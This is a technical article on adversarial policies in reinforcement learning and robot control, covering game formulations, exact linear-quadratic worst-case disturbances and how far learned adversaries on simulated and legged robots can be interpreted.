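# Interpreting learned adversarial policies in reinforcement learning and continuous control

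## Adversaries trained to make another agent fail

An adversarial policy is a controller that learns by trial and error to make another trained agent fail. It may push a walking robot off balance, play against the agent, or corrupt its sensor readings. Researchers build these adversaries mainly to find an agent's weaknesses before it is used, and the attacks often succeed. It is less clear whether a person can describe what a successful adversary is doing, and whether such a description reveals much about the attacked agent's robustness.

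### Reinforcement learning and continuous control

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores how well the action served the task. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, based on these rewards. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network.

One of the simulated robots that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used will serve as an example. Walker2D is a flat, two-legged figure with seven rigid links and six motorised joints. At each time step the policy receives 17 numbers, which include the joint angles and velocities, and returns six, one command per joint. A physics simulator computes where the body goes next, and a reward function scores the result, for instance by giving more for forward progress and nothing after a fall. Training changes the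 network's weights so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning.

The walker's task is continuous control because its actions are real numbers, whereas a Go program picks one point from a finite board. The walker's errors also accumulate, since each action changes the state from which the next one starts. Learned controllers like this now run on real machines, and their builders routinely test them by pushing them. *ADAPT* (2026), for example, describes a walking policy for a humanoid robot that was trained with pulls of up to 40 newtons and tested with pulls of up to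 60 in simulation and with an operator's pushes on the real robot. With an adversary, the pushes are learned instead of picked by hand.

### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

Adding an adversary puts a second decision-maker into the walker's world. The usual model is a two-player Markov game. In the notation of Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, the game has a set of states, a set of actions $A_\alpha$ for the adversary and $A_\nu$ for the victim (the trained agent under attack), a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward function for each player. The game is zero-sum when one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Both policies then pull on a single quantity $J$, the victim's expected total reward, in opposite directions:

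$$\max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that at least one exists when the sets of states and actions are finite. Joint angles and forces are continuous, so this guarantee does not directly apply to robots.

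Such games are hard to learn because the best action depends on what the other player will do, and the other player is learning too. Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. Suppose the world is in state $s$ and the adversary picks an action $a_\alpha$. The victim's network, its weights now fixed, draws an action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$. The simulator combines the two actions and produces a new state $s'$. For a given $s$ and $a_\alpha$, the overall chance of reaching $s'$ is therefore

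$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. Averaging over the victim's actions in the same way gives the adversary's expected reward. Both quantities depend only on the current state and the adversary's own action, which is what a Markov decision process requires. The victim has become part of the environment, on a par with gravity and friction, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. An exact solution would be what *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a best response: no other opponent could hold this victim to a lower total.

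The adversary has no access to the victim's weights, so $T_\alpha$ is unknown to it even when the physics is known. It has to learn from repeated play, as Gleave and colleagues point out. The reduction also assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current state. In three of their four games, the victims were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Strictly, that memory is part of the state, so the problem still has one learner, but the adversary cannot observe the whole state.

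### Forces, other bodies and altered readings

A disturbance adversary applies forces to the victim's body. For Walker2D, Pinto and colleagues had it choose a two-dimensional force on each foot at each time step. They reasoned that a mismatch between simulator and reality acts like an extra force, so a walker that withstands well-chosen forces should also cope with the mismatch. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion. The force limit matters because, as they observe, an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the victim from completing the task.

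An opponent adversary controls another player or body in the victim's world, such as the goalkeeper in a penalty shootout between simulated humanoids. It can affect the victim by touching it or merely by appearing in its observations. Gleave and colleagues chose this kind of attack for its realism. A pedestrian, for example, can change what a car's camera records only by moving as pedestrians can. Gleave told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2020 that anyone who could add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensors would have much easier ways of breaking the robot. The simulated opponents are also constrained, since their limbs cannot intersect and a goalkeeper loses if it leaves its area.

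An observation adversary alters the victim's sensor readings or commands within set limits. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised the case of sensor readings. The world stays in its true state $s$, but the policy acts on a false state $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set of nearby states. The paper's example is a car that receives a wrong satellite position and steers correctly for that position instead of its real one. The victim's policy can be frozen here too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of $\hat{s}$ as the adversary's action, so the probability of reaching $s'$ becomes $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s, a)$, where $\pi$ is the victim's policy and $p$ describes the unaltered physics.

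Some studies combine these kinds of access. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal through its orientation estimate, its velocity commands and, in simulation only, external forces. They did not attack the joint sensors, whose errors are negligible in practice, unlike those in orientation estimates. The adversary in *Keep on Going* (2025) alters both a humanoid policy's observations and the actions it sends to the motors.

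The type of attack limits what we can conclude from a victim's failure. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that an altered observation affects the rest of a run only if it changes the victim's decision, whereas an altered physical state affects everything that follows. An observation adversary can therefore succeed only by making the victim act wrongly. A disturbance adversary may knock over a body that no controller could have kept upright, and an opponent adversary can win either way.

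All of this differs from the best-known adversarial attacks, the small pixel changes that make an image classifier give a wrong label. There the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, that changes the classifier's output as much as possible:

$$\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the change in its output. The classifier maps one input to one output, and an attacker with access to the network can compute which pixel changes have the most effect. But a robot's failure builds up over many steps, and an adversary may choose an action with no immediate benefit to cause a fall later. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2021), a strong earlier attack left two simulated robots stationary, earning less than a tenth of their normal reward.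 The learned adversary made them run in the wrong direction and earn a large negative reward.

### Training together or against a frozen victim

Pinto and colleagues train the two agents in alternation. They hold the adversary fixed for a number of updates while the protagonist (their name for the victim) learns, then hold the protagonist fixed while the adversary learns. They repeat this cycle 500 times for most of their robots. Each half-cycle is an ordinary single-agent problem because the other agent is fixed. The victim's half is harder with an adversary that alters the victim's observations, because the victim never receives the true state even when the adversary is fixed, so Zhang and colleagues gave their 2021 victims a memory.

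Alternating training uses the adversary to make the protagonist robust. The procedure can be unstable because each side keeps changing the problem that the other has just learned to solve (*UACER*, 2025). In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) found that training the two sides alternately or simultaneously can fail to converge. They address this by having the attacker learn faster than the protagonist.

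Gleave and colleagues instead attacked victims that were already trained, and never updated them during the attack. They argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it. Their adversaries trained for only 20 million time steps, compared with 680 to 1,360 million for the victims. Gleave conceded to Filan that this setup is a little unfair, and compared it to playing chess again and again against someone with amnesia until some move reliably provokes a blunder. Adversaries can learn faster still if they can read the victim's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. In a simulated football game, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) found that adversaries with this access did as well after 5 million steps as adversaries without it did after 50 million.

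The training set-up affects what there is to interpret in an adversary's policy. An adversary trained against a frozen victim is fitted to one network. If the two were trained in alternation, the adversary has trained against many successive versions of the victim, and some of its behavior may be left over from earlier ones.

The adversary's reward also matters, and it need not be zero-sum. Shi and colleagues observe that a walking robot's reward mostly measures how accurately it follows the commanded speed, so an adversary that minimised this reward might make the robot walk badly without ever falling. They instead penalised the adversary for every step on which the robot had not failed, and added bonuses for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the joints past their torque limits. An observer who concludes that this adversary's strategy is to shake the robot is therefore partly describing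 the reward it was trained on.

### What counts as adversarial

Casper and colleagues separate three properties that the word "adversarial" can imply. An adversary is effective if it makes the target fail, target-specific if it works against one particular target, and subtle if an observer would find it hard to detect. Classic adversarial images are effective, subtle and typically target-specific, although many also work on other classifiers. Casper and colleagues require only effectiveness for a policy to count as adversarial, and they report that they knew of no related work that made subtlety part of the definition.

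That definition is broad enough to make a strong sumo wrestler an adversary to a weak one. People who find adversarial policies strange are usually thinking of target-specific ones, which beat one good player without playing well. Testing for target-specificity requires running the adversary against other victims, because a high success rate against the original victim is not enough to establish it.

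Liu and colleagues note that the attacks of Gleave and colleagues are easy to spot even in still images, and later proposed a subtler attack that only partly controls the other agent. At each step, that agent follows the adversarial policy with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ and its normal policy otherwise. They prove that, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's expected total reward changes by at most $2\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$. This guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the total reward cannot exceed 100, and the bound passes 100 once the attacker controls more than one step in 200. Liu and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

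### What it does, why it works, and what else would work

Someone who inspects a successful adversary can ask what it does, why the victim fails, and what other weaknesses the victim has. A good answer to the first question is a human-readable strategy, a short description that predicts the adversary's actions and that a person could carry out or counter. Even an entirely accurate description can leave the other two questions unanswered.

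The same visible attack can make a victim fail for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish errors in the neural network, which may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, from an intrinsic weakness of the policy. They demonstrate the policy weakness in a small grid world with a goal and several traps. The agent stored its policy in a table, so there was no network to make errors, and it reached the goal easily without interference. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one square drove it into a trap again and again. Smoothing the network would fix only the first kind of fault.

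A similar ambiguity arises in teams. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack in which the adversary takes over one member of a cooperating group. The group might fail because of the adversary's influence or because it has lost a member. Making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply. Distinguishing such explanations requires an intervention, as when Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the victim.

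Training produces one adversary, which can settle on the first reliable way to win and leave the victim's other weaknesses undiscovered. Its success shows that the victim is at least this exploitable, but gives little indication of how many other ways there are to beat it. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with a simulated ANYmal robot walking forward at 0.4 metres per second. They first allowed the adversary to push sideways in one direction only, and it learned to topple the robot. They then retrained the controller against those pushes and trained a new adversary that could push either way. It toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes from the side that the first adversary could not use. Because the experiment created this gap deliberately, it does not show how often such gaps occur in practice. It does show that even a perfect explanation of the first adversary would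 not have revealed the weakness that the second one exploited.

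## Worst disturbances that can be derived exactly

In linear-quadratic control problems, the worst disturbance can be calculated from a formula, without training an adversary. In these problems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the costs are squares of these quantities. Walking robots do not fit this description, but the class is still useful because it shows what a fully interpretable adversary looks like and lets researchers compare a learned adversary with the exact solution.

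### The game behind H-infinity control

Engineers studied worst-case disturbances decades before deep learning. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace the problem to Bulgakov, who asked in the 1940s how far a bounded input can drive a system from its target. In the early 1960s Gadzhiev and Stikhin recast the question as a game between a controller and a disturbance. In the 1980s Zames reformulated it as what is now called H-infinity control.

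H-infinity control rates a closed loop, meaning the physical system together with the controller acting on it, by how strongly it amplifies disturbances. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, and let $z_t$ be whatever the controller should keep small, such as displacement and control effort. The system starts at rest on its target. Its H-infinity norm is the square root of

$$\sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t \|z_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2},$$

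the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy that any disturbance can approach.

The game version replaces the ratio with a price. The adversary maximises $\sum_t (\|z_t\|^2 - \gamma^2 \|w_t\|^2)$, so each unit of disturbance energy costs it $\gamma^2$. If no disturbance can make this sum positive, the norm is at most $\gamma$. (This $\gamma$ is the customary symbol in control theory and has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

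A small norm also protects against errors in the model, as Morimoto and Doya explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (conference paper 2000, journal version 2005). They represent a modelling error as an extra force that depends on the system's own output. By the small-gain theorem, a closed loop with norm at most $\gamma$ stays stable under every stable modelling error whose amplification is below $1/\gamma$.

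### A worked example

Take a body whose displacement from its target is a single number $x$. Left alone, it drifts away, and each step multiplies the displacement by 1.5. A controller pushes back with a force $-kx$. The closed loop is then

$$x' = c\,x + w, \qquad c = 1.5 - k,$$

where $w$ is the adversary's push. The controller is fixed, and the adversary maximises the sum of $x^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$ over all future steps.

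Suppose that the best total the adversary can get from displacement $x$ is $P x^2$ for some number $P$. This total must equal the current step's score plus the best total from the next state:

$$P x^2 = \max_w \left[ x^2 - \gamma^2 w^2 + P (c x + w)^2 \right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\gamma^2 w = P(cx + w)$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{P c\, x}{\gamma^2 - P}.$$

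This is a maximum only if $\gamma^2 > P$. Otherwise a bigger push always pays. Putting the formula for $w$ back into the equation and dividing by $x^2$ leaves a condition on $P$ alone:

$$P = 1 + \frac{c^2 \gamma^2 P}{\gamma^2 - P}.$$

Control theorists call this a Riccati equation. With several state variables, $P$ becomes a matrix, but the derivation follows the same steps.

Let $k = 1$, so that $c = 0.5$, and let $\gamma^2 = 6$. The equation has two solutions, 1.5 and 4. The larger one would give $w = x$ and a displacement that grows by half at every step, so the smaller one is the adversary's value. With $P = 1.5$, the worst push is $w = x/6$. Starting from $x = 1$, the undisturbed body returns to its target with a total squared displacement of about 1.33. With the pushes, each step shrinks the displacement to two thirds instead of one half, and the total rises to 1.8. The pushes use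 0.05 units of energy, which are weighted by 6, and subtracting this penalty of 0.3 from 1.8 gives 1.5, which equals $P$.

When the penalty falls to $\gamma^2 = 4$, the two solutions merge at $P = 2$, the worst push becomes $w = x/2$, and the closed loop becomes $x' = x$. The body no longer returns to its target, and the system is on the edge of instability. The adversary's total approaches 2 as the push gain approaches one half from below, but it is zero for $w = x/2$ itself, because the penalty cancels the score at every step. For $\gamma^2$ below 4, the equation has no real solution and the adversary's total has no upper bound. The H-infinity norm of the closed loop without the push is therefore 2. The push $w = x/2$ is also the smallest modelling error that can destabilise the system, as expected from the small-gain theorem.

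### The same body with a different controller

A more aggressive controller with $k = 2$ gives $c = -0.5$, so the body overshoots its target at every step. Because $c$ enters the equation for $P$ only as a square, $P$ is again 1.5 at $\gamma^2 = 6$, but the worst push is now $w = -x/6$, in the opposite direction.

Someone watching the first adversary would probably describe its policy as "push the body further the way it is already displaced", and someone watching the second would probably say "push the body back towards its target". Each rule predicts its own adversary perfectly and fails on the other. The first rule even helps the overcorrecting controller, because the closed loop becomes $x' = -x/3$ and the total squared displacement falls from 1.33 to 1.125.

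In both cases, the adversary pushes in the direction the body is about to move, with a third of the force needed to double that movement's end point ($w = cx/3$). Applying this rule requires knowing $c$, which contains the controller's gain $k$. The physics of the body is the same in both cases. The rule therefore describes the victim and the adversary together, and is neither a fact about the body alone nor a strategy that the adversary could use against another victim.

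### A limit instead of a price

Studies of learned adversaries more often limit the force than penalise it. Suppose the adversary may choose any force with $|w| \le 1$ without penalty, and maximises the sum of $x^2$ over a fixed number of steps. The best force at each step is then either $1$ or $-1$.

The reason is convexity. For any fixed sequence of pushes, every later displacement is a straight-line function of the starting displacement, so the sum of squares is a convex function of it, one that curves upwards. The adversary's best total $V(x)$ is the largest of these sums over all possible sequences, and the largest of several convex functions is convex too. At each step the adversary chooses $w$ to maximise $V(cx + w)$. Any allowed $w$ is a weighted average of the two extremes, with weight $\lambda = (1+w)/2$ on $+1$, so convexity gives

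$$V(cx + w) \le \lambda V(cx+1) + (1-\lambda) V(cx-1) \le \max\{V(cx+1), V(cx-1)\}.$$

No intermediate push can beat the better extreme. Since $V(x) = V(-x)$ by symmetry, the better extreme is the one that moves $cx$ further from zero, so the adversary pushes with $+1$ when $cx$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. At $cx = 0$ the two are equally good. Switching between the two extreme allowed values in this way is called bang-bang control.

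The two controllers again produce adversaries that look quite different. In both cases the body starts from rest and the first push is $+1$. With $c = 0.5$, the adversary keeps applying the same push, and the displacement goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. With $c = -0.5$, it reverses its push at every step to match the overshooting, and the displacement goes through 1, −1.5, 1.75 and −1.875. *On the optimal control problem for a class of monotone bilinear systems* (2016) uses a general form of the first case, in which the worst disturbance for a positive system (one where non-negative inputs keep every state non-negative) is a constant signal.

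Full force therefore reveals little about the victim, since it follows from the limit and the convexity, but the timing of the reversals depends on the controller.

The shape of the limit also matters when the push has several components. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) studies linear systems with a cap on the length of the disturbance vector at each step, and proves that the worst disturbance always lies on the boundary. In two or more dimensions, the direction of the push can still turn smoothly, because that boundary is a circle or a sphere. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) derives the corresponding result for a class of nonlinear systems in continuous time. A cap on the length gives a full-strength push in the direction in which the victim's value falls fastest, whereas a separate cap on each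 component makes each component jump between its extremes. Learned attacks on four-legged robots also show such jumps, which may be partly due to how the researchers defined the limits.

A third option is to give the disturbance a fixed energy budget for the whole run. Mannini and Rawlings show that, even for a linear system, the optimal controller is then linear, and equal to the standard H-infinity controller, only inside an ellipsoid around the target. Outside it, the controller has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. They also doubt that a budget is realistic, because it rewards saving energy until the right moment, which wind and sensor noise don't do. The same objection applies, less strongly, to any learned disturbance adversary that observes the victim's state.

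### Learned solutions compared with exact ones

Morimoto and Doya made an early comparison of this kind. Their victim, which they call the actor, applied a torque to balance a 1-kilogram, 1-metre pendulum while a second learner, the disturber, tried to upset it. The pendulum is almost linear near the upright position, so they could solve the Riccati equation for $\gamma = 2$ and compare the solution with the learned results.

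The comparison had two versions. In the first, the program learned only the value function, which had three parameters, and computed the actions of both the actor and the disturber from its slope. The three parameters converged to the Riccati solution. In the second, the actor and the disturber were separate learners. Each had one gain for the angle and one for the angular velocity, and these gains "almost converged" to the analytic values.

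This success is limited evidence because Morimoto and Doya gave each learner the exact form of the true answer, a quadratic value function and linear policies, so it had only a few numbers to find. They also started from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum. For the full task of swinging the pendulum up from below, they had no analytic solution, so they tested the outcome instead. The robust controller still worked when they raised the weight to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, while a standard controller failed. This is evidence that the controller was robust, but it doesn't show whether the disturber had found the worst disturbance.

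Similar checks have continued on harder linear problems, such as $\mu$-synthesis, in which the engineer knows where uncertainty enters the system and designs a controller for that structure. The standard method alternates between improving the controller and adjusting a scaling factor. *Model-Free $\mu$ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops a version that learns both steps from samples. *Model-Free $\mu$-Synthesis* (2024) tests a different learner on a 1985 example whose best solution is known to have a controller gain of 0 and a scaling factor of 0. The learner finds this solution, but the alternating method, even when given the system model, stops at a gain of 8.485 and a scaling factor of 72. Without the known answer, an observer could easily have mistaken that point for the solution.

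### When alternating training becomes unstable

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar used the linear-quadratic game to examine the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues. They gave the learners exact gradients, so that nothing could go wrong through noisy data. The scheme failed anyway, in two ways, on a system with a single state variable:

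$$x' = 2.7x - 0.45u - 0.15w.$$

The controller's rule is $u = -Kx$ and the adversary's is $w = -Lx$. The controller minimises the sum of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736\,w^2$, and the adversary maximises it. At the equilibrium, $K$ is about $-5.50$ and $L$ is about $0.88$.

The first failure starts from the controller $K = -4.6$, which is stable without disturbances because each step multiplies the displacement by 0.63. But its H-infinity norm, with the disturbance penalty included, is about 1.3, and the adversary has a finite best response only if that number is below 1. When the adversary trains against this frozen controller, its gain therefore grows until the system is unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the same hazard more generally, noting that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a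 powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller.

In the second, less obvious failure, Zhang, Hu and Başar start from $K = -6.6$, which passes the test. The adversary trains properly and settles at $L \approx -2.56$. When they then freeze the adversary and train the controller, the controller drifts into instability even with minute learning steps. The controller's cost subtracts the penalty on the adversary's action. With the adversary's rule frozen, this penalty is about $13.6x^2$ per step, far more than the $x^2$ added for the displacement. The controller can thus lower its cost by correcting less and letting the body drift away, because a larger displacement increases the adversary's penalty. At $K \approx -2.9$, where the body stops returning, the controller's cost per step is still negative, at about $-4x^2$.

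This example also shows the reversal from the worked example. At $K = -6.6$ the controller overcorrects and the adversary's best response pushes the body against its displacement, whereas at the equilibrium the controller undershoots slightly and the adversary pushes the body in the direction of its displacement. Someone who stopped the alternation early and described the adversary would get the direction of the equilibrium strategy wrong.

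To fix this, they start from a controller that passes the test and let the adversary reach its best response before each small update of the controller. They prove that this procedure converges to the equilibrium and that every controller along the way also passes the test. If the initial controller fails the test, they first lower its H-infinity norm directly. With this step done first, even simple alternating updates reached the equilibrium from $K = -4.6$.

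It is hard to say how much of this carries over to the robots of Pinto and colleagues. Their adversary has a force limit and no penalty for using force, so the second failure cannot occur in the same form. The first clearly corresponds to an adversary that is too strong for the controller it currently faces. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address that problem by training on the ratio of cost to squared disturbance, so a larger push helps the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the push's energy. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the compared methods at every force level, including one beyond the training range. The ratio resembles the H-infinity norm, which covers every possible disturbance. But they point out that the ratio describes one controller against one learned adversary, so their method has no formal guarantee.

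### Neural victims, contacts and altered readings

The formula for $w$ depends on the victim being linear. If the victim is a neural network, the adversary's value is no longer $Px^2$ and there is no Riccati equation to solve. A smooth network is nearly linear close to a balance point, so the formula may still describe small pushes there, but a successful adversary drives the victim away from that region.

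For nonlinear systems, Lutter and colleagues derive an exact formula for the worst disturbance in terms of the slope of the value function. They need a known model in which the control enters linearly, and a reward that separates into a state part and an action part. But the value function must be computed numerically and may not have a short description, so interpreting the adversary's policy then requires interpreting the value function.

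For neural victims, the worst-case damage can usually only be bounded, from below by the damage a learned adversary does and from above by a computed limit. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) uses convex optimisation to compute an upper bound on the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. The bound holds for all disturbances but doesn't identify a particular one, so it provides no strategy to interpret. Searching directly for the worst disturbance becomes harder as runs get longer because, as *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2022) notes, the number of quantities to search over grows with the time window.

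Contacts break the convexity argument too. A walker obeys different equations when its foot is on the ground than when it is in the air, so the worst push for the same displacement may reverse direction within a fraction of a second. The worst push can also be an intermediate one. For example, when a foot passes over a narrow gap, a moderate push may drop it in while a stronger one carries it across. A learned adversary that uses less than its full force may therefore be responding to such a feature, or it may be undertrained.

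Altered sensor readings fit the linear game well as long as the victim is linear. If the controller in the worked example reads $x + \delta$ instead of $x$, it applies $-k(x + \delta)$, and the closed loop becomes $x' = cx - k\delta$. The false reading therefore has the same effect as an external push of $-k\delta$, except that the victim's own action produces it. The two controllers, $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, amplify external pushes equally, with a norm of 2. Against false readings their norms are 2 and 4, so the overcorrecting controller ($k = 2$) is twice as vulnerable. A test with only external pushes would not show this difference. A neural victim replaces the constant $k$ with a function that can change abruptly between neighbouring readings, so the size of the error no longer bounds the size of the push in any simple way.

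## Plots of the forces a learned adversary applies

A walking robot with a neural controller has no Riccati equation to solve, so researchers train an adversary, record the forces it applies and look for a pattern. Pinto and colleagues did this for two of their disturbance adversaries, drawing the forces as arrows on pictures of the robots and asking whether the learned policies were "human interpretable".

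### Arrows on a pendulum and a one-legged robot

Pinto and colleagues gave both players the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. They trained them with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much a policy can change in one update. For the one-legged Hopper, the adversary has about 5,000 adjustable weights, so an observer has to work out its strategy from its behaviour. The strategy of Morimoto and Doya's linear disturber could be read directly from its two gains.

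The researchers also decided where each adversary could push, so that it would concentrate on the robot's weak points:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Protagonist's commands | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers the adversary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | 4 | 1 | centre of the pole | 2 |
| HalfCheetah (torso and two legs) | 17 | 6 | torso and both feet | 6 |
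| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | 8 | 2 | centre of the body | 3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 | foot | 2 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 17 | 6 | both feet | 4 |

These choices partly determine the adversary's strategy in advance. For example, if it can push only on the Hopper's foot, any strategy it learns will attack the foot.

On the inverted pendulum, the protagonist keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart along a line. When the cart is still and the pole is tilted, the adversary pushes the pole further in that direction. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is vertical, the adversary pushes in the direction of the cart's motion. The pole then falls forward unless the cart speeds up to get back underneath it, which can take the cart out of bounds. Pinto and colleagues add that a push in the opposite direction would be less effective, because the protagonist could steady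 the pole by slowing the cart.

The Hopper's adversary pushes horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot is in the air and pulls upwards while the foot is on the ground. The upward pull counteracts gravity and reduces friction, because the maximum friction between the foot and the floor is proportional to how hard the foot presses down. The foot therefore slips more easily when the leg pushes off.

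Both descriptions are short, and a person could act on them, so they look like human-readable strategies. But there is little evidence that they predict the adversary's actions. The pictures cover only two of the five robots, and Pinto and colleagues call the pendulum task easy and chose which moments to show. An adversary that pushed left or right at random would match a rule in two given situations one time in four.

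The rules also don't determine the force in most situations. The pendulum pictures only show cases where the cart is at rest or the pole is vertical. If the cart moves right while the pole tilts left, one rule implies a push to the left and the other a push to the right. Adding to a displacement works against a controller that corrects too little but not against one that overshoots, as the linear example showed, so the pendulum rule may fail against another protagonist.

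The researchers could have settled much of this with three checks. They could have counted how often each rule gives the direction of the actual force, replaced the network's forces with the rule's and compared the damage, and reversed every force to test the claim that the opposite direction does worse. They had the simulator and the trained networks, but they report none of these checks. They also trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, but the plots don't show whether the 50 adversaries apply similar forces.

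### An adversary rewarded for falls

Shi and colleagues studied a larger robot, the four-legged ANYmal, and plotted whole attack sequences over time. They attacked two controllers. One is a simple "blind" network whose 48 inputs describe the robot's own body and the commanded speed. The other also uses scans of the terrain and had been used by a team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground environments.

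Against the blind controller, the adversary pushes the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. It receives the same observations as the controller and chooses a new push at every control step. Its reward at each step is $-1$ if the robot has not yet failed, plus the bonus

$$c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\Big(0, \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\lim}} - 1\Big).$$

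$g_z$ is $-1$ when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the body's roll and pitch speeds, and $\tau_j$ is the torque in joint $j$, which counts only above the joint's limit. To provoke falls, the researchers set the three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5. Rolling the body at about 4.5 radians per second then earns the adversary a shaking bonus of 1, which cancels the penalty for not having failed yet, so the adversary gains from violent falls as well as quick ones.

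Shi and colleagues also tested the blind controller with four standard disturbances: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions that changed every two seconds, and a single impact of 0.2 seconds. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary toppled the robot every time. The force limit alone therefore does not explain the falls, and the adversary's success must come from the timing and direction of its pushes. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of timing and direction, because the adversary could also change its push far more often than the random tests did.

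The attack on the competition-winning controller is harder to read from a plot. It had much tighter limits: 15 newtons on the feet, 3 degrees of error in the estimated orientation, and changes to the commanded velocity of up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second. Within these limits, no single kind of attack could make the robot fall, but any two together could. A plot of the forces alone would therefore miss part of the strategy, because the forces make the robot fall only when combined with false orientation readings or altered velocity commands.

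### Smoothing the attack

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced attacks that jump between their extreme values. Convexity explains such bang-bang signals in linear systems, but it is at most part of the reason for them in a walking robot. Shi and colleagues considered these jumps unrealistic and added a penalty on how sharply the adversary's output can change with its input.

The measure of sharpness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

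$$\|f(s) - f(s')\| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly for a network is difficult, but a simple upper bound exists. Layer $i$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_i$ and adds a constant, which cancels when we compare two inputs. If no entry of the input changes by more than $d$, no entry of the output changes by more than $d\,\|W_i\|_\infty$, where

$$\|W_i\|_\infty = \max_j \sum_k |W_{i,jk}|$$

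is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Common activation functions between the layers, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, never enlarge a difference. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the layers' norms, and the adversary's objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{bonus}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|W_i\|_\infty,$$

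where $\theta$ stands for all the adversary's weights, $r_t^{\text{bonus}}$ is the bonus above, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother policy.

This penalty limits how much the push varies with the robot's state, but it does not directly limit how fast the push varies over time. For the one-dimensional body from the previous section, the worst push under a force limit was constant against the undershooting controller. A constant push has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it incurs no penalty. The worst push against the overcorrecting controller reversed at every step. The rule $w = -0.6x$, cut off at the force limit of 1, eventually produces the same full-strength reversals from any nonzero starting displacement. Under this rule the push changes gradually with the state, but a plot over time would show it jumping between $+1$ and $-1$.

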